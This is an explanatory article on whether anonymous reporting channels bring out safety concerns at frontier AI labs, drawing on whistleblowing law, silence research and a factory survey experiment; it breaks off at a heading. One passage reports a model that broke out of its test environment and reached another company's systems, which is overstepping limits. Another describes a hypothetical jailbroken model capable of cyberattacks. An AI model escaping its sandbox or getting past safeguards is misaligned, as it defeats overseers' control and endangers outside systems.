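# Do anonymous reporting channels surface safety concerns in AI research organizations?

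## What a reporting channel is and what it has to achieve

A reporting channel is a way for people inside an organization to bring a problem to someone who can act on it. Hotlines, web forms, compliance officers, ombudsmen and ordinary conversations with a manager are all channels. Banks, hospitals and airlines have run formal channels for decades. Frontier AI labs, the few companies that build the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), adopted them later. California now requires the largest of these labs to offer an anonymous channel.

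The main argument for reporting channels in AI is that some people in a company may know about risks that others don't. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that the people who helped create a model will often be the only ones with the information and expertise to identify its risks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, list whistleblower protections and outside testing among the main ways to get such information out of the labs. A channel inside the company has the more immediate purpose of informing the executives who decide whether to release a model, because they may not know what its testers know.

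### Anonymous, confidential and named reports

Channels differ most in who learns the reporter's name. Someone making a named report goes openly to a manager, a colleague or an official channel. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and keeps the name from others. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it and cannot look it up.

*Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), makes the same division but defines anonymity more loosely. ISO counts a report as anonymous if the reporter did not disclose their identity. A web form with no name field would meet that definition even if the company's servers logged which laptop sent the report, but it would fail the stricter test of whether anyone could look the reporter up. Confidentiality also has limits, since ISO allows the recipient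 to pass the name to people who need to know it and to disclose it where the law requires.

Reporting channels also differ in where the report goes. In everyday speech "whistleblowing" usually means going to a regulator or the press, although ISO also applies the word to reports inside the organization. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report breaches of EU law. Its opening chapter, *Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, defines internal reporting as communication within the organization, external reporting as communication to the competent authorities, and public disclosure as putting the information in the public domain. The directive requires member states to encourage staff to use internal channels before external ones. While the law was being negotiated, the Council of the European Union explained this preference by saying that internal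 channels help to resolve risks early and avoid unjustified damage to reputations. It also wanted reporters to stay free to choose a channel, and to keep their legal protection if they went straight to an authority.

The directive lets each member state decide whether organizations must accept anonymous reports. But if an employer later identifies and punishes someone who reported anonymously, that person has the same protection as any other reporter. Such punishment is retaliation, which means harming someone for having reported. It ranges from dismissal to quiet exclusion from work, and ISO's examples include changed duties, poor performance ratings and isolation.

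### Voice, silence and the culture around a channel

Most concerns never reach a formal channel. Workplace researchers use "voice" for raising a work problem with someone who could act on it, and "silence" for knowingly withholding it. An engineer who notices a flaw and decides not to mention it is silent in this sense, but one who overlooks it is not.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that speaking up will not bring punishment or humiliation. This definition comes from *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), which studied 51 teams in a manufacturing company and found that teams with more psychological safety also showed more learning behaviour. Because the belief is specific to each team, neighbouring teams with the same hotline can differ widely in psychological safety.

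A speak-up culture is broader. Staff throughout the organization share the expectation that they will routinely raise problems openly and see them dealt with. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* describes an official equivalent, and most of its definition covers what happens after an employee speaks up. Managers encourage employees to raise safety concerns, review those concerns promptly, rank them by potential safety significance, and tell the person who raised each concern what came of it.

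Outside assessors of AI labs can see little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded labs on their safety frameworks, the published rules by which a lab tests and safeguards its most capable models. OpenAI's framework scored 25% on "speak-up culture" because it refers to a policy on raising concerns but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The score is fair to the document, but it is very little evidence of whether a junior researcher at OpenAI would contradict a team lead in a meeting.

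### Rule breaches, hazards and judgement disputes

"Safety concern" covers several different things, and a channel that handles one well may be useless for another.

A rule breach is a broken commitment. Suppose a lab's safety framework requires testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before every major release, and a team that is behind schedule skips the test. The reporter can point to the rule and the missing result, and an investigator can check both without learning who reported. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, lets any employee raise a potential violation and commits the company to tracking and investigating it.

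A hazard is a danger that no rule covers. For example, an evaluator might find that a new model does something dangerous that nobody had thought to test for. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) cite a real case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It used a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that if an employee had seen the danger beforehand and told the government, it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. Most US whistleblower protections for private-sector workers cover specific forms of wrongdoing, and a warning about a model may not describe any.

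A judgement dispute is a disagreement about acceptable risk. For example, two researchers read the same test results, and one thinks the safeguards are good enough for release while the other does not. Nobody skipped a test or hid a finding. An investigator can establish what each researcher knew, but cannot substantiate the view that a risk is too high the way they could substantiate a claim that a test was skipped.

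US law on federal employees makes nearly the same distinctions. The U.S. Department of Justice summarizes the statute as protecting disclosures of lawbreaking, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", gross mismanagement and similar abuses. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title excludes communications about policy decisions that officials lawfully had the discretion to make, unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal one of those wrongs. Plain disagreement needs another outlet, so the nuclear regulator has a "differing professional opinion" programme for its employees and contractors whose conscientious judgement differs from an established staff view (NRC, 2015; reissued as NRC, 2023).

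Real cases will often mix different kinds of concern. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company whose evaluators find that its new model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that defeats the safeguards), can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees consider easy to get around, releases the model, and misdescribes the test results in public. The cyberattack ability is a hazard. The disagreement over whether the safeguards suffice is a judgement dispute. The public misdescription may break a rule, though Bullock and Arnold call the legality of the whole affair "highly uncertain". An employee who reports only the misdescription will probably prompt a compliance investigation, after which the company could correct its statement and keep selling the model.

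### From noticing a problem to fixing it

Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational dissidence*, an early theoretical paper on whistleblowing, modelled it as a process with two sides: the decisions of members who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing, and the reactions of those in authority. For a safety concern at a lab it helps to cut the process more finely, into five steps:

1. Someone notices the problem.
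2. That person reports it.
3. The recipient believes the report, at least enough to look into it.
4. The concern reaches a person with the authority to change the plan.
5. The organization fixes the problem in time.

ISO's guidelines have four stages (receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding), which all take place after someone has made a report. Noticing a problem and deciding to report it come earlier, so a company can carry out all four stages perfectly and still get few reports. The words "in time" in the last step also matter more at a lab than in a fraud case. An investigator who finds embezzlement a year late can still recover some of the money. If the concern is that a model is too dangerous to release, a correct finding a month after the release comes too late to serve most of its purpose, and if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained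 model), nobody can recall them.

The chance that a problem gets fixed through this route is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the concern passed the earlier ones. Even if the chance were 0.8 at each of the five steps, a figure invented for illustration, only about one problem in three would be fixed this way (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Anonymity plausibly helps with some steps and hinders others. It may make people more willing to report, but it may also make their reports harder to believe and investigate, since nobody can go back to the reporter and ask for evidence such as a log file. The example below uses invented numbers. It starts with someone who has already noticed a problem and combines the last three steps into a single probability that a report leads to a fix.

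| Invented scenario | Chance of a report | Chance that a report leads to a fix | Chance that the problem gets fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named reporting only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Anonymous channel; everyone who reports uses it | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Anonymous channel; only people who would otherwise stay silent use it | 0.50 | 0.50 (average) | 0.25 |

Between the first two rows, the number of reports rises by two thirds but the result barely changes, so a lab that counted only reports would greatly overstate its improvement. With reports at 0.50, the chance of a fix must stay above 0.36 for the lab to gain anything.

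Staff can still go to their managers after a lab opens an anonymous channel. The comparison of the first two rows leaves this out, and the bottom row includes it. If the people who would have spoken openly still do (0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18), and another 0.20 come forward only because they can hide their names (0.20 × 0.35 = 0.07), the total rises from 0.18 to 0.25. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether the channel brings in people who would have stayed silent or diverts people who would have given their names. On these numbers, each diverted reporter lowers the total, because a named report is worth more than an anonymous one (0.60 versus 0.35).

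The number of witnesses also matters. If five people notice the same problem and decide independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one does is about 0.83 when each has a 0.30 chance of reporting and 0.97 when each has a 0.50 chance. Anonymity adds little in that case, because someone would probably have reported the problem anyway. It adds most when only one or two people know, which is also when the reporter is easiest to identify. The independence assumption is generous, though, because five people with the same manager may have the same reason to keep quiet.

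AI labs have published almost no data from which anyone could estimate the real figures.

### The Right to Warn letter

The demand for anonymous channels in AI became public in mid-2024, after a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The company had been asking departing employees to agree never to criticize it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity.

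On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven of the thirteen signed by name, and only one of those seven, at Google DeepMind, still worked for either company. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

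The signatories complained partly that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Most of their concerns were therefore about hazards and judgement disputes. They asked companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, provide "a verifiably anonymous process" for raising risk-related concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed.

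The signatories asked for a "verifiably" anonymous process, which suggests that a reporter should be able to check the anonymity instead of taking the employer's word for it, though they did not propose a method. They wanted reports to go to the company's board, regulators, and an independent organization with relevant expertise. Anonymity is meant to get more people to report. The choice of recipients affects what happens after a report is made, because a board can overrule a chief executive, and outside experts can judge a technical claim without a stake in the launch date. In return, the signatories accepted that employees should try such a process before going to the public, once an adequate one existed.

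OpenAI replied, in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. The hotline predated the letter by about two months. OpenAI says that reports of "potential legal or policy violations" made through the hotline go to its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, and that certain issues pass to the board's audit committee. This is a sensible way to handle a report of a skipped test, but it is much less clear what those teams would do with a researcher's view that a model's safeguards are too weak. The arrangement also includes no independent experts.

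William Saunders, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter, put the request more simply to a US Senate subcommittee that September. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told lawmakers that if they wanted insiders to communicate about problems, they had to make it "safe and easy", with a clear point of contact and legal protection for those who use it. He attached the letter, but his own list did not mention anonymity.

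The letter also had critics inside the labs. TIME quoted Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, who argued that safety work there depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His objection is strongest against public disclosure, which the signatories themselves treated as a last resort. It is weaker against an anonymous route to the board, but people who suspect that an unnamed colleague may report what they say in a meeting could still start saying less. Achiam made his argument on social media under his own name, while the four OpenAI employees who signed the letter while still working there chose to remain anonymous.

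## Why staff who see a safety problem stay silent

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited through part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. Of the 40, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to tell their bosses about a work problem they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The researchers sorted the reasons people gave for staying silent into eight groups.

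| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or junior rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming someone else | 20% |
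| An unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 20% |

Most interviewees gave more than one reason, so the shares overlap. The sample is small, and people who study for an MBA after work may worry more than most about annoying a boss. Interviewees also talked mostly about underperforming colleagues, flawed processes and pay, which are very different from a dangerous AI model. However, one man at a not-for-profit organization said that he and his colleagues usually didn't tell project directors about gaps in the research. The table is more useful as a list of reasons people stay quiet than as an estimate of how much each one matters at a lab.

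### Fear of harm

More of the interviewees feared a bad reputation or a damaged relationship than feared punishment. One research engineer kept quiet because he did not want to lose the favour of a partner at his firm who gave him access to a lot of information. Milliken and colleagues argue that such losses build on each other, so that someone known as difficult loses colleagues' trust, then drops out of important discussions, and eventually cannot get enough cooperation to do the job well. Researchers at AI labs probably depend on colleagues in much the same way for computing time, code reviews and places on interesting projects. A rule against retaliation is hard to enforce when the harm is that colleagues stop inviting someone to meetings.

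Most studies ask people how they would act in an imaginary case, which makes it harder to establish how much fear changes what they do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and separated intended reporting from actual reporting. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to what people said they would do than to what they had done. A lab that asks its staff whether they would report a safety problem should therefore be careful about treating their answers as predictions of what they will do.

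*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) compared real and imagined decisions about reporting wrongdoing in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Nearly a fifth had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company and said whether they had reported it. The others said how likely they would be to report an imaginary case. Fear of retaliation went with less reporting in both groups, but the link looked stronger in the real cases. Each extra point of fear, on a five-point scale, went with a drop of 0.32 points in actual reporting and 0.08 in intended reporting.

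This seems to contradict the earlier meta-analysis, but some of the gap may come from the scoring. Oelrich scored every real decision as either 1 or 5, while people imagining a case could also choose 2, 3 or 4. When Oelrich kept only the people who answered "very unlikely" or "very likely" and used a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, the two effects were close (−0.40 for real decisions and −0.35 for imagined ones) and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The survey supports the view that fear matters in real decisions, but it is weaker evidence on whether people underestimate it beforehand. People who stayed silent may also remember more fear than they felt, because fear is a respectable reason for silence.

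### Belief that nothing will change

Oelrich's measure of fear combines three answers: whether the person feared consequences at work, whether they feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly, and whether they doubted that their identity would stay confidential. The second is about the futility of reporting. The three answers correlated closely enough to form one reliable scale, so employees who expect punishment also tend to expect a poor investigation. Offering these employees anonymity addresses only part of what stops them from reporting.

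A quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned the futility of speaking up. One said the problem was more "their inability to hear me" than his own inability to communicate. Some had learned this from what happened to others. A woman at a financial firm knew that someone had already raised the issue with the boss. The boss had told that person not to expect any more, so she concluded that she would get nowhere either.

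Interviews cannot easily show whether people stay silent because they think speaking up is futile or just give that as an excuse afterwards. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan tested a related idea, that people keep quiet because they feel powerless, in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees across many industries. NYU Stern's summary of the work, *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key role. The experiment is useful here because it does not depend on people's own explanations for their past silence.

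The belief that reporting won't change anything probably deters staff most when the concern is a disagreement over judgement. Someone who discovers a skipped test can hope that the right executive doesn't know about it, but a researcher who has already argued in a meeting that a model's safeguards are too weak, and lost, has much less reason to think that repeating the argument to the same executives through a web form will change their minds.

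### Unspoken rules about challenging a boss

People also keep quiet when nobody has threatened them and they have no particular reason to think speaking up will fail. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. The first study, based on interviews at a large corporation, found that such beliefs made staff reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. The second surveyed people to see whether the same beliefs existed more widely. The last two developed questionnaires for five of the beliefs and found that the answers helped predict silence beyond what other known factors explained.

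The research blog post *Implicit voice theories* (2012) lists the five. In slightly plainer words, they are:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things, so criticism of it will feel personal.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- Don't go around your boss.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Only the last of these is plainly a fear of punishment, while the others are closer to good manners. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, an article in the trade press, quotes Detert and Edmondson's remark that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". Someone who feels this way may not think of themselves as afraid, and might truthfully say in a survey that their manager is approachable.

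Two of these rules could be particularly troublesome at an AI lab. The demand for solid data suits a research culture, but an early sign of a hazard may be one strange result that nobody can yet reproduce. If an evaluator waits for evidence that would satisfy a sceptical colleague, the model may already be on sale by then. The other is the rule against going around the boss, which staff break whenever they use a hotline to the board or the compliance team. Anonymity makes it safer to break this rule, but it doesn't make doing so feel any more proper.

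### The assumption that someone else will report

A problem that everyone knows about can go unreported because each person expects someone else to raise it, which psychologists call the bystander effect. *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), a summary from the University of Maryland's business school, describes three studies in which Insiya Hussain, Subra Tangirala and two colleagues looked for this effect at work. In a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought many others knew about. Experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults had similar results.

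The result held in all three studies when the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. This suggests that people who are neither afraid nor resigned can still stay silent because of diffusion of responsibility, the feeling that speaking up is nobody's job in particular.

However, the finding concerns each person's willingness to report, and a lab needs only one good report. In the earlier example, five independent witnesses each had a 0.30 chance of reporting. Each one's chance would have to fall to about 0.07 before the five together did no better than a single witness at 0.30. The summary does not give the size of the drop, so five witnesses may still be better than one. The risk that nobody reports is greatest when a problem is so widely known that everyone assumes management must have heard. Milliken and colleagues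 also found signs of this. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

Secrecy could strengthen the assumption that someone else has already reported the problem. When someone objects openly in a meeting, everyone present hears the objection and can judge it. Nobody can see whether a colleague has used an anonymous channel, so an employee who wants an excuse to do nothing can suppose that one has. This is an inference from how such channels work, and Hussain and her colleagues did not test it.

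### People who reported anyway

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, from intelligence to energy. For each case, they searched interviews, news reports and academic work for evidence of what had encouraged the whistleblower, what had held them back and what happened afterwards.

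The three most common deterrents were fear of retaliation (43–83% of cases), social consequences such as lost standing (47–77%), and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%). The lower figure in each range counts only the clear cases, and the upper figure adds every case where the evidence was unclear. The ranges overlap too much to rank the three.

The fear of retaliation had some basis. Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped the careers of 17–30%.

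Only four of the 30 (13%) sought anonymity, and two of those four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. All four went to journalists or to WikiLeaks, so the figure is almost no evidence of how often employees would use an anonymous channel inside a company.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded and that it favours famous cases, in which an anonymous whistleblower is probably less likely to appear. They attribute the low share of anonymous cases partly to this bias and partly to the stress that whistleblowers were under, which may have affected their decisions. The bias probably affects the retaliation figure as well, because a case is more likely to become famous when a company fires someone for reporting than when a manager listens and quietly fixes the problem. The 57–67% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the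 risk an engineer at a lab takes by telling a manager about a failed test. But famous cases are the ones that employees hear about, so employees may well judge their own risk by them.

Similar care is needed with figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to people whose tips lead to large enough penalties. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites the SEC's 2021 annual report as showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to deal with the problem inside their organizations. AIWI takes this as evidence that most insiders speak up internally first.

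Most people who received SEC awards for their tips had first given their employer a chance to act, but this doesn't show what share of witnesses report internally or how often internal reports work. Award recipients are a tiny and unusual group. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips (the awards will often have been for tips from earlier years). Everyone in the group eventually went to the SEC, so it excludes employees who told no one and those who told a manager and saw the problem fixed.

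The same problem would affect a count showing that most retaliation followed internal reports. If three-quarters of people who report concerns go to their employer first, about three-quarters of retaliation would follow internal reports even if internal and external reporting were equally dangerous. Comparing the risks requires knowing how many people used each route and what happened to them. Studying silence also requires data on people who used neither. Oelrich's survey includes witnesses who stayed silent, but it covers fraud and corruption, where the wrongdoing is usually much clearer than in a dispute about the safety of a model.

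### Staff at AI labs

There is little direct evidence about AI staff. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs, and says a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would be useless, or even a trap. At least one former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone had taken training on the internal whistleblowing process. Another person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

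AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and it campaigns for better whistleblowing systems. People who agree to talk to such a group may be less happy with their employers than their colleagues are. The interviews show that these worries exist at the labs, but not how common they are. Still, the expectation of subtle consequences closely resembles what Milliken and colleagues heard from employees in other industries two decades earlier.

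AIWI has since developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft AI, xAI and Meta, and plans to publish a report on the results. The survey asks what stops people from speaking up and which channels they know about. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey's web page, but says in the FAQ on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to help screen out people who don't work at a lab. AIWI may mean different kinds of data, but an employee who is already nervous can't easily tell whether it does.

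Researchers at the University of Manchester interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organizations. The university's announcement, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), does not give the number of interviews. The engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, and many described safeguards they wanted but felt unable to put in place. They blamed deadlines, tick-box compliance and rewards for speed over rigour. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in organizations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The sample is broader than the frontier labs, and most of the problems are more ordinary than the catastrophic risks that worry many lab employees. But a hotline would do little good for these engineers, because their managers may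 already know about the problem and have decided that the deadline matters more.

Some features of work at a frontier lab could make staff more or less likely to speak up about a safety problem. The following effects are plausible, but nobody has measured their size.

Labs pay staff partly in unvested equity, which is shares or similar rights that staff receive only if they stay for a set time. Employees who lose their jobs before then can lose a great deal of money, so they have a strong reason to avoid trouble. Their stake in the company's future may also make them want executives to hear about a problem before it becomes a disaster, which is a reason to report it internally rather than to a regulator or journalist. Once the equity has vested, a wealthy employee may be freer to speak than most people, unless the company can still threaten to take it away, as OpenAI did in its old exit agreements.

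**Secrecy agreements.** Employees who have signed a secrecy agreement may not know what they can legally tell a regulator, or even a colleague on another team, so it is safer to say nothing. But if the agreement appears to prohibit all outside reporting, employees may raise more concerns through the internal channel, where they can discuss confidential work.

Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, so a reputation as a troublemaker could follow someone from one lab to the next. To illustrate how much income a whistleblower might give up, they cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. But such offers also show how badly competitors want experienced researchers. A top researcher who falls out with one lab may find another job within weeks, while a junior evaluator or a contractor may not.

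Many people join a lab because they believe its work will make AI safer. Loyalty to that mission can lead them to speak up when the company falls short of it, but it can also keep them quiet if they think a delay would help a less careful competitor. Beri and Baker found moral motives in at least 87% of their 30 whistleblowing cases, and clear evidence in only two that worry about harming the organization had held someone back. This is weak evidence that loyalty rarely keeps staff quiet, because a sample of whistleblowers excludes anyone whom loyalty silenced completely.

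### Which causes anonymity can remove

Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to stay silent with an expected-utility calculation, in which people weigh each possible outcome by how likely they think it is. They add that fear can make people overestimate the dangers. With that caution, a simple version of the calculation helps to separate the causes that anonymity can affect from those it can't. Suppose that someone reports only if

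*p* × *V* > *q* × *H* + *e*

where *p* is the chance that this person's report makes the difference between the problem being fixed and not, *V* is how much they care about fixing it, *q* is the chance that someone identifies and harms them for reporting, *H* is how bad that harm would be, and *e* is the effort of making the report. Anonymity works mainly by lowering *q*. In the invented examples below, *V* and *H* are both 100 and *e* is 2.

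| Invented situation | *p* | *q* | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named report | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10 | 17 | Stay silent |
| Anonymous report | 0.10 | 0.05 | 10 | 7 | Report |
| Perfect anonymity, but management rarely listens | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Stay silent |
| Perfect anonymity, but a colleague will probably report | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Stay silent |

In the first two rows, only the fear of being identified keeps staff silent, and anonymity reduces that fear enough for them to report. Anonymity addresses much of the fear of retaliation, being labeled negatively and damaged relationships, provided that colleagues cannot guess who made the report. It doesn't address the fear of harming someone else, because a report can hurt the colleague it is about no matter who sent it.

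In the third row, which represents futility, even perfect anonymity fails because the person sees almost nothing to gain from reporting. Anonymity may add to the problem if staff expect managers to take an unsigned report less seriously. For example, if *p* fell from 0.10 to 0.06 in the second row, the person in that row would go back to staying silent.

Diffusion of responsibility can also make a report seem unlikely to matter. If a report has a 10% chance of getting the problem fixed, but there is a 90% chance that a colleague will make an equally good one anyway, a person's own report makes the difference only about 1% of the time. This reasoning is sound for each individual, but if everyone overestimates how likely the others are to act, the problem may go unreported.

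Uncertainty is harder to put into the formula. An evaluator who gets an alarming result may not know whether it reflects a real danger or a bug in the test. Anonymity would spare them some embarrassment if it turned out to be a bug, but it would not help them find out. A knowledgeable colleague might help, or the kind of advice service that Beri and Baker recommend for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. Someone who follows one of the rules that Detert and Edmondson describe, such as not going over a manager's head, may never weigh the risks of speaking up.

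## Whether anonymity brings out more reports

The most direct test of whether anonymity brings out more reports would be to offer it to a random half of an organization's staff and count the genuine problems each half reports. A survey experiment in two Bangladeshi garment factories comes closest. Most other experiments use imagined cases, and hotline providers' published figures have no comparison group.

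### An experiment in two garment factories

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, worked with a clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people and wanted to know how its supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute tried to recruit 3,578 workers by phone, outside working hours, and surveyed 2,245 of them. They asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type of mistreatment, the interviewer read out a list of examples, and the worker gave a single yes or no for the whole list.

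The researchers randomly assigned the workers to nine groups, which received different combinations of three changes to the survey. In the comparison group, the interviewer asked the questions directly and also asked for the worker's production line and supervisor. In the first change, called hard garbling, the survey system recorded one in five "no" answers as "yes". In the second, workers did not have to name their team or supervisor. In the third, the interviewer first chatted with workers about family and hobbies to build trust.

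| Harassment by the supervisor | "Yes" in the comparison group | Effect of garbling | Effect of not asking about the team | Effect of building trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | +4.5 points | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | +4.4 points | +2.8 | −0.9 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | +4.8 points | +0.5 | +1.9 |

The figures for garbling already exclude the answers that the system switched. Reports of physical and sexual harassment almost quadrupled, and reports of threats rose by 45%. The relative increases are large partly because so few workers said yes to a direct question, but four or five extra disclosures per hundred workers is still a lot. The company's own complaint channels had apparently missed most of the problem. About 1% of workers had reported physical harassment internally, based on what workers in the directly questioned groups said about their earlier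 complaints. For the share who had experienced it, the estimate from the garbled survey was 5.7%.

None of the effects in the last two columns was statistically significant. These include the effects of leaving out questions about the team, the change most like ordinary anonymity, such as a web form with no name field. But the estimates are imprecise. For threats and physical harassment, the margin of error includes an effect as large as that of garbling.

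The survey in the experiment was confidential but not anonymous, since the interviewers called workers on numbers from the company's personnel department and heard every answer. Garbling added deniability, because a worker whose "yes" leaked could plausibly say that the system had put it there. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people disclose more when a leaked record can't be used against them, but much weaker evidence that removing names from a form would have the same effect.

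The workers averaged less than seven years of schooling, and some may have misunderstood the procedure. About 9% of those in the garbled groups got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When the researchers changed all of these people's answers to "no", garbling still raised reporting of each type of harassment by between 3.6 and 3.8 points. The explanation of garbling probably didn't produce the results by making workers trust the survey more in general. Straight afterwards, the interviewers asked everyone a different sensitive question without garbling, about supervisors obstructing requests for leave, and workers in the garbled groups were no more likely than the others to say yes.

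But the interviewers had also told the garbled groups that it was "safe to report an issue". Boudreau and colleagues accept that they can't completely separate the effect of this reassurance from that of the garbling. They suggest a follow-up experiment that uses the same words but switches only one answer in a hundred. If reports rose just as much, the reassurance would probably explain most of the increase.

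### How garbled answers work

Garbling leaves every "yes" unchanged and turns a known share of "no" answers into "yes". A recorded "yes" could therefore come from someone who reported harassment or from someone who denied it.

Let *p* be the share of "no" answers that the system switches. If a share *r* of workers mean to say yes, the share of recorded "yes" answers is *r* + *p*(1 − *r*). Rearranging this gives the correction:

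true rate = (observed rate − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* is 0.20 and the system records "yes" for 28% of workers. The true rate is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80, or 10%. Out of 1,000 workers, 100 answered yes and 900 answered no, and the system changed 180 of the 900 to "yes." Only 100 of the 280 recorded "yes" answers, or 36%, are real. If a supervisor obtained the list and punished everyone recorded as a "yes," almost two-thirds of those punished would have answered no.

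The protection is stronger when the problem is rarer. At the 5.7% rate the researchers estimated for physical harassment, only about 23% of recorded "yes" answers would be real. However, the "true rate" here is the share of workers who meant to say yes. This may differ from the share who suffered harassment, because it leaves out victims who were still too afraid to say yes and includes any false accusations.

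The idea of adding noise to sensitive answers dates from the 1960s. In the older version, called randomized response, each person secretly rolls a die and says "yes" regardless of the truth if certain numbers come up. But people who are afraid of saying "yes" often ignore the die and say "no", and if enough of them do this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. With hard garbling, the system itself changes some "no" answers to "yes", so there will be "yes" answers even if every worker says "no". However, workers have to trust whoever runs the system to do what they promised.

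Noise also makes the results less precise, which matters for an organization much smaller than a clothing manufacturer. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 mean to say yes. If the system gives every "no" an independent 20% chance of switching, the formulas in Boudreau and colleagues imply that the estimate will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If the system instead chooses exactly 20 of the 100 people in advance and records a "yes" for them whatever they say, the typical error falls to about 1.5 points. The researchers used a version of this second method in the factories, setting two of every ten answers to "yes". They note that this method protects workers somewhat less if the data leak.

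A company can use a garbled survey to estimate how common a problem is, but a recorded "yes" contains no details and is often false, which limits what management can fairly do about it. Boudreau and colleagues think that sending a supervisor to a training seminar might be a reasonable response, but that firing one would not be. A lab that used the method to ask about skipped safety tests could check its test records if the estimate was high. It would still need a channel for someone to report which test the lab had skipped.

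### Experiments with imagined cases

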